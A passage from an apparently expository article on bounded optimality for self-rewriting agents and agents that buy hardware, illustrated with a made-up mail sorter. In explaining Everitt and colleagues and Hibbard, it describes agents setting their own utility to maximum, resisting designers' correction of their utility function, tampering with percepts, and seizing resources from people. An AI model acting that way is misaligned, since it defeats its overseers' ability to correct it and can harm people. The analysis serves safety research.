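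One theorem from this paper is relevant to the choice of machine. Suppose a post office has two bins and resets the sorter's memory to the same state before the second and third letters. From the third letter on, the sorter gets a reward of 1 for using a different bin from the one it used for the second letter, and 0 for using the same bin. After each letter that earns 0, the office resets the memory again. A deterministic sorter makes the same choice whenever it starts from the same memory, so it never earns anything. A sorter that tosses a coin earns 0.5 per letter on average. Orseau and Ring prove that in such environments every deterministic agent does worse than one that acts at random. A pseudo-random number generator doesn't help if its seed is in the memory that the office resets. The bounded-optimal program therefore earns at least 0.5 per letter on average on a chip with a hardware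 source of randomness, while every program earns 0 on a chip without one.

Orseau and Ring also try to design an agent that takes the possibility of tampering into account. Such an agent doesn't know what time it is or what it has done before. To choose an action it has to estimate which environments could have produced its present memory, which depends on its past actions, which depend on what it remembered then. They break this circle by counting all possible sequences of past actions equally:

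$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_{t,\,a_{1:t},\,q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})_t = m} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|\mathcal{A}|^t}$$

The probability of a memory $m$ is a sum over every environment $q$, time $t$ and action sequence that would produce it. Each term is weighted by the environment's prior weight $w_q$ and by $\gamma_t$, which must shrink with time ($\Gamma$ is the total of the $\gamma_t$), and is divided by the number of possible action sequences of that length.

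Suppose an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, finds ten 1s in its memory. One possible environment faithfully records the agent's actions, and another writes a 1 at every step whatever the agent does. Only one of the 1,024 possible action sequences leads the first environment to produce this memory, while all of them lead the second to do so. Before prior weights are applied, the second environment therefore gets 1,024 times as much credit, even if the agent always chooses 1. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

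A designer who ranks whole programs doesn't need the sorter to calculate any of this, because programs that check their memory too little or too much score lower. The designer still needs probabilities for how often and in what ways the world damages memory. Without them, the ranking returns to F.

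## Does the definition cover a program that rewrites itself?

The definition covers a program that rewrites itself on a fixed machine. In the 1995 equations, the program $l$ stays the same for the whole run, but the internal state changes at every step. That state is a string of bits that can encode instructions, so a program can store code there, run it, and overwrite it with different code at the next step. The part that never changes can be tiny, such as a loop that fetches the next stored instruction and carries it out. Any such program that fits on the machine is in $\mathcal{L}_M$, so Definition 6 already ranks it against programs that don't rewrite themselves.

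Russell and Subramanian don't mention programs that rewrite themselves in their definitions. Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to assume that bounded optimality includes programs that can optimise every aspect of themselves, and they write out the resulting value equation.

### What rewriting costs and what it earns

A fixed program can imitate any self-rewriting program, but it may run more slowly. In the deadline example, the three rules took 2, 5 and 7 seconds and the best program earned 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules are stored code and the fixed loop needs two machine steps for each stored instruction, so every rule takes twice as long. The rules of quality 0.5 and 0.7 now take 10 and 14 seconds and earn nothing, because the last possible deadline is at 10 seconds. The rule of quality 0.2 finishes at 4 seconds and earns 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than half the original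 value.

This slowdown depends on the machine. A chip that executes instructions straight from its working memory, as ordinary computers do, has no extra loop to run. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a constant slowdown. A program meets it if, on a machine made faster by some fixed factor, its worst score is at least as good as any other program's worst score on the original machine. The scores are compared across environments of equal complexity, and the condition has to hold only once the environments are complex enough. Doubling the chip's speed would restore the imitation's 0.25, but the looser standard doesn't change how fast the letters arrive, and on the original chip the imitation still earns 0.12.

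Rewriting itself can be worth the lost time when a program has little memory. In a made-up case, a sorter's memory holds one sorting rule, and 100 letters arrive. After 50 letters, the style of handwriting changes. The old rule sorts 70% of the first 50 letters correctly but only 10% of those in the new style. The sorter can learn a new rule that sorts 70% of the new letters correctly, but it leaves five letters unsorted while learning, and these add nothing to its score.

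| Program (made up) | First 50 letters | Last 50 letters | Total | Fits in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rule | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 40 | yes |
| Replaces the rule | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 45 × 0.7 = 31.5 | 66.5 | yes |
| Holds both rules | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 70 | no |

Replacing the rule is worthwhile here whenever at least six letters remain. But if the style switched back and forth every ten letters, a sorter that rewrote its rule at every switch would earn 38.5, less than the 40 it would earn by never rewriting. Bounded optimality counts the five lost letters like any other loss, and neither rewards nor penalizes a program for rewriting itself.

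Russell and Subramanian instead put the learning algorithm outside the agent. It trains one rule for each possible running time and estimates each rule's quality, and the designer then assembles the best sequence. They prove that if each rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule of its size, and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the assembled program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. For example, with errors of 0.02 and 0.01, it loses at most 0.04 per letter. The learner's running time doesn't count against the program, because the learner isn't running on the sorter's chip.

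At the end of the paper, they consider agents that do their own learning. If the program is large enough, it may settle into a mostly stable best configuration. A program that is too small, they write, will have to adapt to a shorter horizon and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". The sorter with room for one rule has a program of this smaller kind.

### The value of a program that chooses its successor

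Orseau and Ring consider every policy that needs at most $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and at most $\tilde l$ bits for its code and memory together. They write this set as $\Pi^{\tilde t, \tilde l}$. At step $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ outputs a pair $\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1} \rangle$, which consists of an action and the policy that will run next. The best agent is the starting policy with the highest value:

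$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde t, \tilde l}} V(\pi_1, \lambda)$$

$$V(\pi_t, ao_{\prec t}) := \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{\prec t}a_t)\,[\gamma_t u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the empty history, and the other symbols have the same meanings as for the space-embedded agent. Unlike in that case, the successor reaches the next step exactly as the policy wrote it, because the environment's response $\rho$ depends only on actions and observations. If a policy exceeds its limits, default outputs replace its own.

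The policy has no separate memory, so anything it needs later must go into the code of its successor. A sorter that counts letters rewrites itself slightly after each one, and a sorter that replaces its whole rule makes a larger change of the same kind. The equation's value for each candidate includes the rewards of all its later successors. With 50 letters left and equal weight on each, that value is 5 for a sorter that keeps the old rule as its successor and 31.5 for one that uses five of them to produce a new rule.

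Orseau and Ring note that this definition is uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is computable and respects the limits.

In the first line, the designer maximizes over $\pi_1$ alone. The designer can compare 5 with 31.5 because the example states how accurate each rule will be. The sorter has only the letters that have arrived so far. A bounded-optimal sorter will contain whatever procedure works best on average, perhaps "learn a new rule when too many letters become unreadable", but the definition doesn't explain how a running program could determine that such a change is an improvement.

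### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines* that the program may replace its own code only after proving that the replacement is useful. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

1. The designer loads some initial software with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as the sorter's current rule, which deals with the world. The other is a proof searcher.
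2. The designer also supplies axioms, which the proof searcher may take for granted. They cover how each instruction changes the machine's storage, what computing costs, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, what the initial software contains, and the utility function $u$. They also include the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each gets a share of the search time in proportion to a probability that the designer assigned to it in advance, and shorter programs usually get more. They can extend a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no false step can enter.
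4. Such a program can also propose new code for the machine, called *switchprog*. The searcher then needs a proof of the *target theorem*, which compares the expected utility of two futures from some time $t_1$ onward. In one, a single bit called *switchbit* is 1 and the machine runs the new code. In the other, the bit is 0 and the machine carries on as before:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1), Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 0), Env(t_1)]$$

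5. If the searcher finds a proof and $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit to 1 and hands control to the new code. That code may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In the formula, $s(t_1)$ is everything in the machine's storage at time $t_1$, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and $\oplus$ means that the bit takes the stated value while everything else stays the same.

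The proof only has to show which of the two futures has the higher utility, without calculating either utility. Schmidhuber's example is making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which may be easy to prove worthwhile early in a long life. He also imagines a machine that controls a household agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying in, and work out the details later.

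Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal" in a narrow sense. If the bit stays 0, the proof searcher keeps running and may find better replacements, so a proof that switching now has higher utility also shows that switching now is better than waiting for any of them. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it does not compare the Gödel machine with other programs that could run on the same hardware.

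A Gödel machine can therefore be far from bounded-optimal. Suppose the sorter's proof searcher starts when the handwriting changes, runs without slowing the sorting, and takes 20 letters to find its proof. Those letters earn 2, the next five earn nothing, and the last 25 earn 17.5. The total is 54.5, while a sorter built to replace its rule at once earns 66.5. If the mail runs out before the searcher finds a proof, the total is 40. A designer who expects exactly this change would choose the sorter that replaces its rule at once. The proof searcher is more attractive to a designer who can't predict what will change, but its advantage depends on the probabilities of the possible changes and on how long proofs take.

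Schmidhuber acknowledges some of these limits. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited time must ignore improvements it can't prove useful. One with limited resources must also ignore those whose proofs are too long. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the probabilities assumed at the start are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If the designer's axioms overstate the chance that handwriting will change, the sorter could prove that it should discard a good rule.

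### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A successor that also acts on proofs creates a further difficulty. Suppose the sorter accepts a change only if it can prove, in a formal system $\Sigma$, that the change is safe, and the proposed successor uses $\Sigma$ in the same way but searches faster. The sorter can't check the successor's proofs in advance, because it can't predict which ones the successor will find. It needs a general guarantee that any change the successor proves safe really is safe.

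Löb's theorem blocks this. Write $Prov(X)$ for the claim that $\Sigma$ proves $X$. For any system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, the theorem, as given in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), is:

$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash (Prov(X) \to X), \text{ then } \Sigma \vdash X$$

The sorter tries to prove $Prov(X) \to X$ for every claim $X$ of the form "this change is safe". If it could, $\Sigma$ would prove every such $X$, including the claim that wiping the sorter's own memory is safe. A sorter with sound axioms therefore can't give its successor this general guarantee. This is the Löbian obstacle, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* credits to work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013 on chains of agents that each build the next. A sorter could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but the axioms would then have to get weaker with every generation.

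*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine has a problem even before it changes its code, because it can't affirm the soundness of its present reasoning either. The paper suggests that one response might be to restrict which parts of the code the machine may rewrite. Loosening the standard of trust has its own dangers. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In their model, one naive approach leaves the agent unable to justify obviously safe rewrites. Another allows it to put off an important task forever, roughly because each version can reason that a later one will do it. They call this the procrastination paradox. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds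 that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

None of this affects the designer's ranking, because the designer compares scores. The sorter that replaces its rule scores 66.5 whether or not it can prove anything about the new rule.

### Testing instead of proving

Recent self-improving systems test their new code instead of requiring a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), keeps an archive of coding agents, AI programs that write and edit software. In each round it selects parents from the archive, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents, keeps some and discards the rest. The agents can't edit the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive, so it plays much the same role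 as Russell and Subramanian's designer. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. Choosing parents by their test scores has a weakness, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*: an agent's performance on coding benchmarks does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. They instead judge an agent by its whole line of descendants, a measure that the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

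Tests can also pick the wrong program by chance. Suppose the sorter has two candidate rules, one right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and it tries each on five letters. The worse rule gets more letters right about 25% of the time, and the two tie about as often. A longer test would make fewer mistakes but use up more of the mail. A designer with the right probabilities can rank sorters that test for different lengths of time and choose the best one, but the sorter can't find the best length by testing, because trying out different lengths also uses up letters.

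### Which utility function judges the change?

Both a proof and a test need a measure of success, and a program that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite the measure. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this in two models. Each action includes the name of the agent's next policy in one model and the agent's next utility function in the other. Their example is an agent that should learn to play chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

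Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three ways it could do this. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes it will keep following its current policy, whatever changes it makes. A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what it will do after the changes.

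As a numerical example, suppose the mail sorter gets 70% of letters right and each letter counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its mail is then worth $0.7 / (1 - 0.9) = 7$. The sorter could change its utility function to a constant 1, which would leave it no reason to sort properly. Suppose it then put every letter in the same bin and got 10% of them right.

| Sorter (made up) | Value it gives to no change | Value it gives to the change |
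|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6 |

The hedonistic sorter makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for hedonistic agents in general, by their own measure of value, since no policy can do better than full utility at every step. The ignorant sorter is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident or damage its circuits in some other way. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense when their designers assume that actions can never affect the agent itself, which is the Cartesian split. The realistic sorter refuses the change. The paper's main theorem is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it changes into will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function.

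*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties at random. Schmidhuber makes the same point about the Gödel machine, which can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that the change is useful according to its current one.

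Russell and Subramanian's designer already values programs realistically. A sorter that sets its own utility to 1 and then stops sorting scores badly, because the designer still judges the program by how well it sorts. The value equation for self-rewriting policies is realistic in the same way, since it uses one $u$ throughout and is based on how each successor actually behaves.

The drawback is that the agent also keeps a mistaken utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct an error in its original function. It may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its percepts, as with the delusion box.

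The theorem assumes that the agent has unlimited computation, that it knows the consequences of every change it could make, and that the environment doesn't react to those changes. Such an agent's original policy is already optimal for every possible history, so it has no need to rewrite itself, and the theorem can show at most that rewriting does no harm. Rewriting gained the mail sorter 26.5 letters, but with room for both rules it would have earned 70 without rewriting itself.

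## What if the agent can get more hardware?

A sorter that rewrites its code on a fixed machine is one more program for the designer to rank, but a sorter that buys a faster chip changes the machine that the ranking depends on. In Definition 6, both the set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$, and each program's value, $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$, depend on the machine $M$, so "the best program" is undefined until the designer fixes $M$. More memory enlarges the set. For instance, a larger chip would have room for both specialist networks from the example of the two post offices. More speed changes the values, because the same program finishes sooner.

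In Russell and Subramanian's deadline example, rules of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 took 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline fell at a random moment within 10 seconds. To extend the example, suppose the machine runs twice as fast, so the rules take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, while the deadline keeps the same distribution. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best sequence that runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so we need to compare only seven programs.

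| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast (made up) |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ (quality 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| $r_2$ (quality 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| $r_3$ (quality 0.7) | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| $r_1$ then $r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| $r_1$ then $r_3$ | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| $r_2$ then $r_3$ | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | 0.25 | 0.435 |

When each rule runs alone, $r_2$ beats $r_3$ on the original machine but loses to it on the faster one, where $r_3$ finishes before the deadline 65% of the time and earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Only the sequence $r_2$ then $r_3$ is among the best on both machines. On the original machine, $r_3$ would finish at 12 seconds, too late to be used, so the sorter keeps the answer from $r_2$. On the faster machine, the two rules finish at 2.5 and 6 seconds, and the sequence earns 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.455, the same as $r_3$ alone.

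This agreement depends on the rules' qualities and running times. Each rule has a quality of 0.1 per second of its original running time, and when these ratios are equal, running one weaker rule first gains exactly as much as it loses. If $r_3$ had a quality of 0.8, it would earn 0.52 alone on the faster machine, against 0.495 for $r_2$ then $r_3$, and no program would be best on both machines.

### What is a faster chip worth?

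The scores on the two machines are in the same units, so a designer can put a price on the faster one. Suppose 100 letters arrive, each with its own deadline. A sorter that stays on the original machine earns 25. A sorter that uses $r_2$ for the first letter, buys the faster chip and then uses $r_3$ earns

$$0.25 + 99 \times 0.455 - \text{price} = 45.295 - \text{price}$$

Buying the chip is worthwhile if its price, measured in correctly sorted letters, is below 20.295. Each remaining letter adds 0.205 to the chip's value, so a price of 10 is worthwhile only if at least 49 letters remain.

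Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theory of how earlier work reduces later work, gives a general condition of this kind. Suppose a resource saves $\Delta$ units of work on each of $H$ future tasks, costs $C$ to obtain and costs $\kappa$ per task to maintain. With a weight $\mu$ that converts work into the same units as the other costs, having it is cheaper than doing without once

$$H(\mu\Delta - \kappa) > C$$

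If we count utility gained instead of work saved, the sorter's chip has $H = 99$ and $\mu\Delta = 0.205$. An upkeep of 0.1 per letter would lower the highest acceptable price from 20.295 to 10.395. Sunehag also considers a resource that becomes useful less and less often, at tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its total savings grow only logarithmically with the number of tasks, so the total upkeep, at any fixed rate per task, eventually exceeds them.

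### An upgrade the designer foresees

So far the designer has compared two machines from outside. For the program to buy the upgrade itself, both machines have to be part of one definition. Russell and Subramanian don't discuss this case, but their Definition 3 allows it, because the fixed interpreter it requires can still behave differently depending on what is in its memory. The designer can therefore treat the machine and its upgrade as one larger machine, $M^+$, with a stored bit $b$. At each time step $M^+$ executes some number of instructions if $b = 0$ and twice as many if $b = 1$. This rule never changes, so $M^+$ is a machine under Russell and Subramanian's 1995 definition.

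The program must not be able to set the bit $b$ directly, because the best program would then do so at the first step and pay nothing. The interpreter should set $b$ to 1 only when a particular percept arrives, such as a signal that the new chip is in place. The transition function $f_e$ then has to produce that signal only after the program has taken the action "buy", and the state of the world has to record the payment so that utility can include it. Extra memory can work the same way if $M^+$ contains it from the start and the interpreter blocks access until the bit changes.

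Definition 6 now applies to $M^+$ without any change:

| Program on $M^+$ (made up) | Price 10 | Price 15 | Price 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses $r_2$ throughout, never buys | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Buys after the first letter, keeps $r_2$ | 27.375 | 22.375 | 12.375 |
| Buys after the first letter, switches to $r_3$ | 35.295 | 30.295 | 20.295 |

At a price of 15, the chip is worth buying only if the program also changes its rule. A designer who valued the chip by running the old program on it would reject it. Ranking whole programs avoids this mistake because each row includes both the purchase and what the program does afterwards.

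In Orseau and Ring's version of bounded optimality for self-rewriting agents, every policy that an agent writes for its own future must respect the same limits on steps and memory. The agent can make better use of its steps, but it cannot get more steps or memory. Adding the upgrade bit would make both limits depend on the agent's history.

### Hardware that nobody foresaw

The designer has to write down $M^+$ before the program starts. One bit is enough to cover one chip, and a few more bits cover a catalogue of chips, but the designer must know every chip in the catalogue and how it runs programs. A sorter that designs its own chip may produce one that is not in the catalogue.

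A designer might respond by including every possible speed. Under the made-up numbers above, the best program on a machine $k$ times as fast as the original earns $0.7 - 0.49/k$ per letter, for any $k$ of at least 1.2. This keeps rising with $k$ but never reaches 0.7. If speed were free and unlimited, any program that stopped upgrading at speed $k$ would earn less than one that stopped at $2k$, so there would be no best program. Definition 6 always has a solution only because a single finite machine runs finitely many programs.

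A price restores the solution. If each extra unit of speed costs 1 and the sorter upgrades before the first of 100 letters, it earns

$$70 - \frac{49}{k} - (k - 1)$$

which is highest at $k = 7$, where it comes to 57. But this calculation needs a formula for performance at every speed and a price for each one, and a designer who has both has foreseen the hardware after all.

New hardware may also differ from the old in which programs it can run, and a speed factor can't describe that change. A chip that runs only neural networks can run a different set of programs from a general-purpose processor, and that set might not include the program that ordered the chip.

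The original definitions already cover an extra computer that the sorter reaches through its ordinary percepts and actions. For example, the sorter could send an image to a computer in another building and read the answer from a screen. The machine $M$ stays the same, and the other computer belongs to the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further and makes the agent's own hardware part of the world's state.

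*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates what the program contributes from what outside help contributes, using a theorem about resources. Suppose an agent starts with the information in $A$ and can consult an outside resource $E$. Any question it can settle by revising itself is then computable from $A$ and $E$ together, and if $E$ is computable from $A$, the question is computable from $A$ alone. By this accounting, an ordinary fast computer adds nothing, since a slow one could eventually work out the same answers. Under bounded optimality, however, the faster chip added 0.205 in value per letter, because a correct answer after the deadline has no value. The theorem does help with unusual resources, such as a laboratory instrument whose readings no program could calculate.

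### Comparing machines without acquiring them

Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, does compare programs on different machines. Write $kM$ for a version of $M$ that runs $k$ times as fast, or has $k$ times the memory. Let $V^*_n(l, M)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ gets on $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. By Definition 13, $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there are a single speed-up $k$ and a threshold $n_0$ such that

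$$V^*_n(l, kM) \geq V^*_n(l', M) \quad \text{for every rival } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

Definition 14 uses the average value instead of the worst and drops the condition on complexity, so it needs only a single $k$ such that

$$V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l', M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every rival } l'$$

Definition 14 separates programs that are merely slow from programs that are wrong for the task. In the deadline example, no program scores above 0.25 on the original machine $M$. The rule $r_3$ alone scores 0.21 on $M$ but 0.455 on $2M$, so it meets the definition with $k = 2$. The rule $r_1$ alone never meets it, because its quality is 0.2 and a faster machine cannot raise its score above that.

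The idea comes from the ordinary theory of algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian show that the classical notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of theirs. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program $k$ times as long, because their programs decide when to stop computing and act.

Under the looser standard, a single program can work for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until the real deadline arrives. If that deadline comes at time $t$, the next power of two is less than $2t$, and all the runs up to that one take less than $4t$ in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them in time. In the example the sequence is nothing, $r_1$, $r_1$, $r_3$. On $4M$ it earns about 0.55 with the random deadline, compared with 0.25 for the best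 program on $M$. In simulations of the mail sorter, the universal program on $4M$ also had higher throughput and accuracy at every rate of arriving letters than the program optimised for that rate on $M$.

On the original machine, however, the same universal program earns only 0.16. It runs $r_1$ twice, and $r_3$ would finish at 11 seconds. In Definitions 13 and 14, the faster machine $4M$ is only a standard for judging the program, with no price, delivery date or action that obtains it. The designer who owns $M$ still needs Definition 6 to choose a program to run now, and something like $M^+$ to decide whether to buy the faster machine.

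Russell and Subramanian also speculate that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs "should be stable over reasonably wide variations in machine speed and size", provided the machine is not so small that slight changes in it alter the best design, or so powerful that it can compute the ideal decision in time. The deadline example fits the conjecture and shows why the first condition matters. With the original qualities, $r_2$ then $r_3$ is among the best programs at every speed from 0.7 times the original upwards. But if the quality of $r_3$ is 0.8, a chip only 4% faster makes $r_3$ alone the best program, although it was not among the best before.

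If the conjecture is right, an agent could go through moderate upgrades without a redesign, and the designer would not have to foresee each one exactly. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it concerns only a machine's speed and size, so it doesn't cover a new kind of chip.

### Learning what hardware is worth

An agent deciding on an upgrade while it is running faces a problem that its designer does not. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard considers agents that choose actions by looking ahead and adding up the utility of what would follow. To value a faster chip this way, the agent would have to use its slow chip to simulate the decisions it would make with the faster one, and the environment would keep changing while the simulation ran. The agent would also be relying on its current inaccurate predictions, although better predictions are a main reason to want more hardware.

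Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of itself from its own past. At time $t$ it goes back over each earlier step $i$ and calculates how well things went from then on. Leaving out the parts that deal with human values changing over time, this observed value is

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $u(h_j)$ is the utility at step $j$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later steps, and the denominator corrects for the fact that recent steps have had less time to collect utility. The agent pairs each past action with its observed value and searches for the program that best explains the pairs, giving preference to short programs. That program is its self-model. The agent then uses it to predict the value of each possible next action, including "buy the faster chip", and takes the action with the highest prediction:

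$$v(h_t a) = \sum_{r} \rho(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a)\,r$$

where $h'_t$ is the record of actions and observed values and $\rho$ is the self-model's probability for each value $r$. The agent looks no further than its next action and never simulates the better version of itself. Hibbard also lets the sets of possible actions and observations grow over time, with each old action or observation matched to one in the new set, so an upgrade could add a camera as well as speed. In the 1995 definitions both sets are fixed.

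Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = 0.9$. A sorter that steadily gets a reward of 0.25 per letter has an observed value of 2.5, and one that gets 0.455 has 4.55, so doubling the original speed adds 2.05. The second doubling adds 1.225 and the third about 0.61. If each doubling also takes 1 away from the agent's value, the first two are worthwhile and the third isn't. An agent whose self-model was based only on the first doubling, and predicted a gain of 2.05 from every one, would make the third and end up worse off. The agent has to learn how the gains shrink as well as whether upgrades help. Hibbard thinks this is possible and points to chess, where an approximate relationship between a program's rating and its search depth lets people predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

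The observed values also spread the credit for a purchase to earlier steps. If the sorter pays 1 and speeds up at once, the step where it buys has an observed value of about 3.55. The previous letter has a value of about 3.45, although the sorter did nothing special on it. A self-model needs a varied history to tell which step caused the improvement.

The agent also needs some experience of upgrades. Hibbard proposes three stages. In the first, the agent only learns a model of the environment while others act for it. In the second, its trainers force improvements, damage and self-protective actions on it so that it can learn their effect on its values. In the third, it chooses for itself. So the designer no longer has to know what an upgrade is worth, but someone still has to supply trial upgrades that resemble the later ones.

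A self-modelling sorter is also a candidate on $M^+$. If the price is 15 and the designer knows the accuracy of every rule at both speeds, the program that buys after the first letter earns 30.295, and a sorter that uses letters to find out whether to buy will usually earn less. The self-modelling sorter has an advantage when the designer is unsure of those figures.

An agent that learns the value of hardware loses the guarantee that it will keep its policy. Hibbard proved this guarantee for an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, but his proof assumes that the agent can calculate its values exactly. The proof fails for an agent that has to approximate them and doesn't evaluate its own future policy step by step. He recommends estimating the probability that the agent departs from its designers' intentions and keeping it low. For instance, the program could test whether new hardware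 computes reliably before using it. He also argues against building in a drive to acquire resources, because the agent might then take them from people even when its utility function gave it no reason to.

The value of more hardware can depend on how much other agents have. Hibbard ran experiments in which two programs played matching pennies, a game that one player wins if both pennies show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each program predicted its opponent's moves with a lookup table that grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. The tables started out equal in size, but over a wide range of settings, one program eventually held all the memory and the other could never recover. More frequent random moves made the contest stable, because a larger table doesn't help predict them. Each player's machine depends on how both have played, so a designer looking for a boundedly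 optimal program would have to rank programs on a machine whose memory shrinks when the opponent wins.

### Choosing how much to compute

Other formal work lets an agent choose how much computation to use and counts that use in its utility. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), an agent chooses a Turing machine, which serves as its program. Each machine has a complexity on each input, and the agent's utility can depend on this complexity as well as on the payoff. The paper uses this approach to explain human habits such as giving too much weight to early evidence. In bounded optimality, computing lowers utility only through delay. If utility also depends directly on computation, a designer can represent a sorter that rents computing time and has to decide how much to use on each letter.

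Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, tested a learning version on Atari video games. They started with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program that makes 12 decisions per second of play. They let the agent choose, with each move, whether to repeat it for 1, 2, 4 or 8 of its usual decision periods, and subtracted a fixed amount from its reward for every decision. Averaged across the games, the modified agent made 3.6 decisions per second and outscored DQN in 75% of the games. In the worst case it scored 30% below DQN.

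Both agents made 40 million decisions in training, so the one that decided less often saw more of the game, which could explain some of its gain. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the games where the agent saved the most decisions were not reliably the ones where it improved most. The experiment counts decisions, not electricity or time, and the agent cannot change its hardware or the size of its network.

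Sunehag's framework comes closer to modeling an agent that builds its own resources. The system is fixed, but it has a changing store that can hold programs, learned parameters and unfinished computations, and the agent must do work to add anything to it. Interpreting a stored procedure adds work that grows at most polynomially, though Sunehag notes that this extra work can change which of two procedures performs better. Storage capacity is fixed within each comparison, so the agent can store better tools but cannot expand its memory.

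## What does the definition become when the world itself runs the program?

In every version of the standard so far, something outside the world carries out the program's instructions. In the 1995 equations it is the interpreter $M$, and for the space-embedded agent it is a device with infinite computing power. A real mail sorter has neither, because its processor sits in the same room as the letters and follows the same physical laws. Orseau and Ring therefore remove the outside computer and let the environment compute the agent, which they call a space-time-embedded agent. The world's own laws have to produce each new state of the agent from the last, so running the agent and the environment as two programs on one computer would not be enough for them.

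### Merging the agent's computing into the environment

The derivation starts from the last equation for the space-embedded agent, in which the current policy $\pi_t$ produces a candidate $\pi'_t$ and the environment returns the actual next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. The equation depends on the outside device only through the candidate's probability, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$. Three changes remove this term.

1. Let the environment produce the candidate. Write $\rho'$ for the probability that the world, given everything up to now including the current policy, turns that policy into the candidate $\pi'_t$. This replaces $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$.

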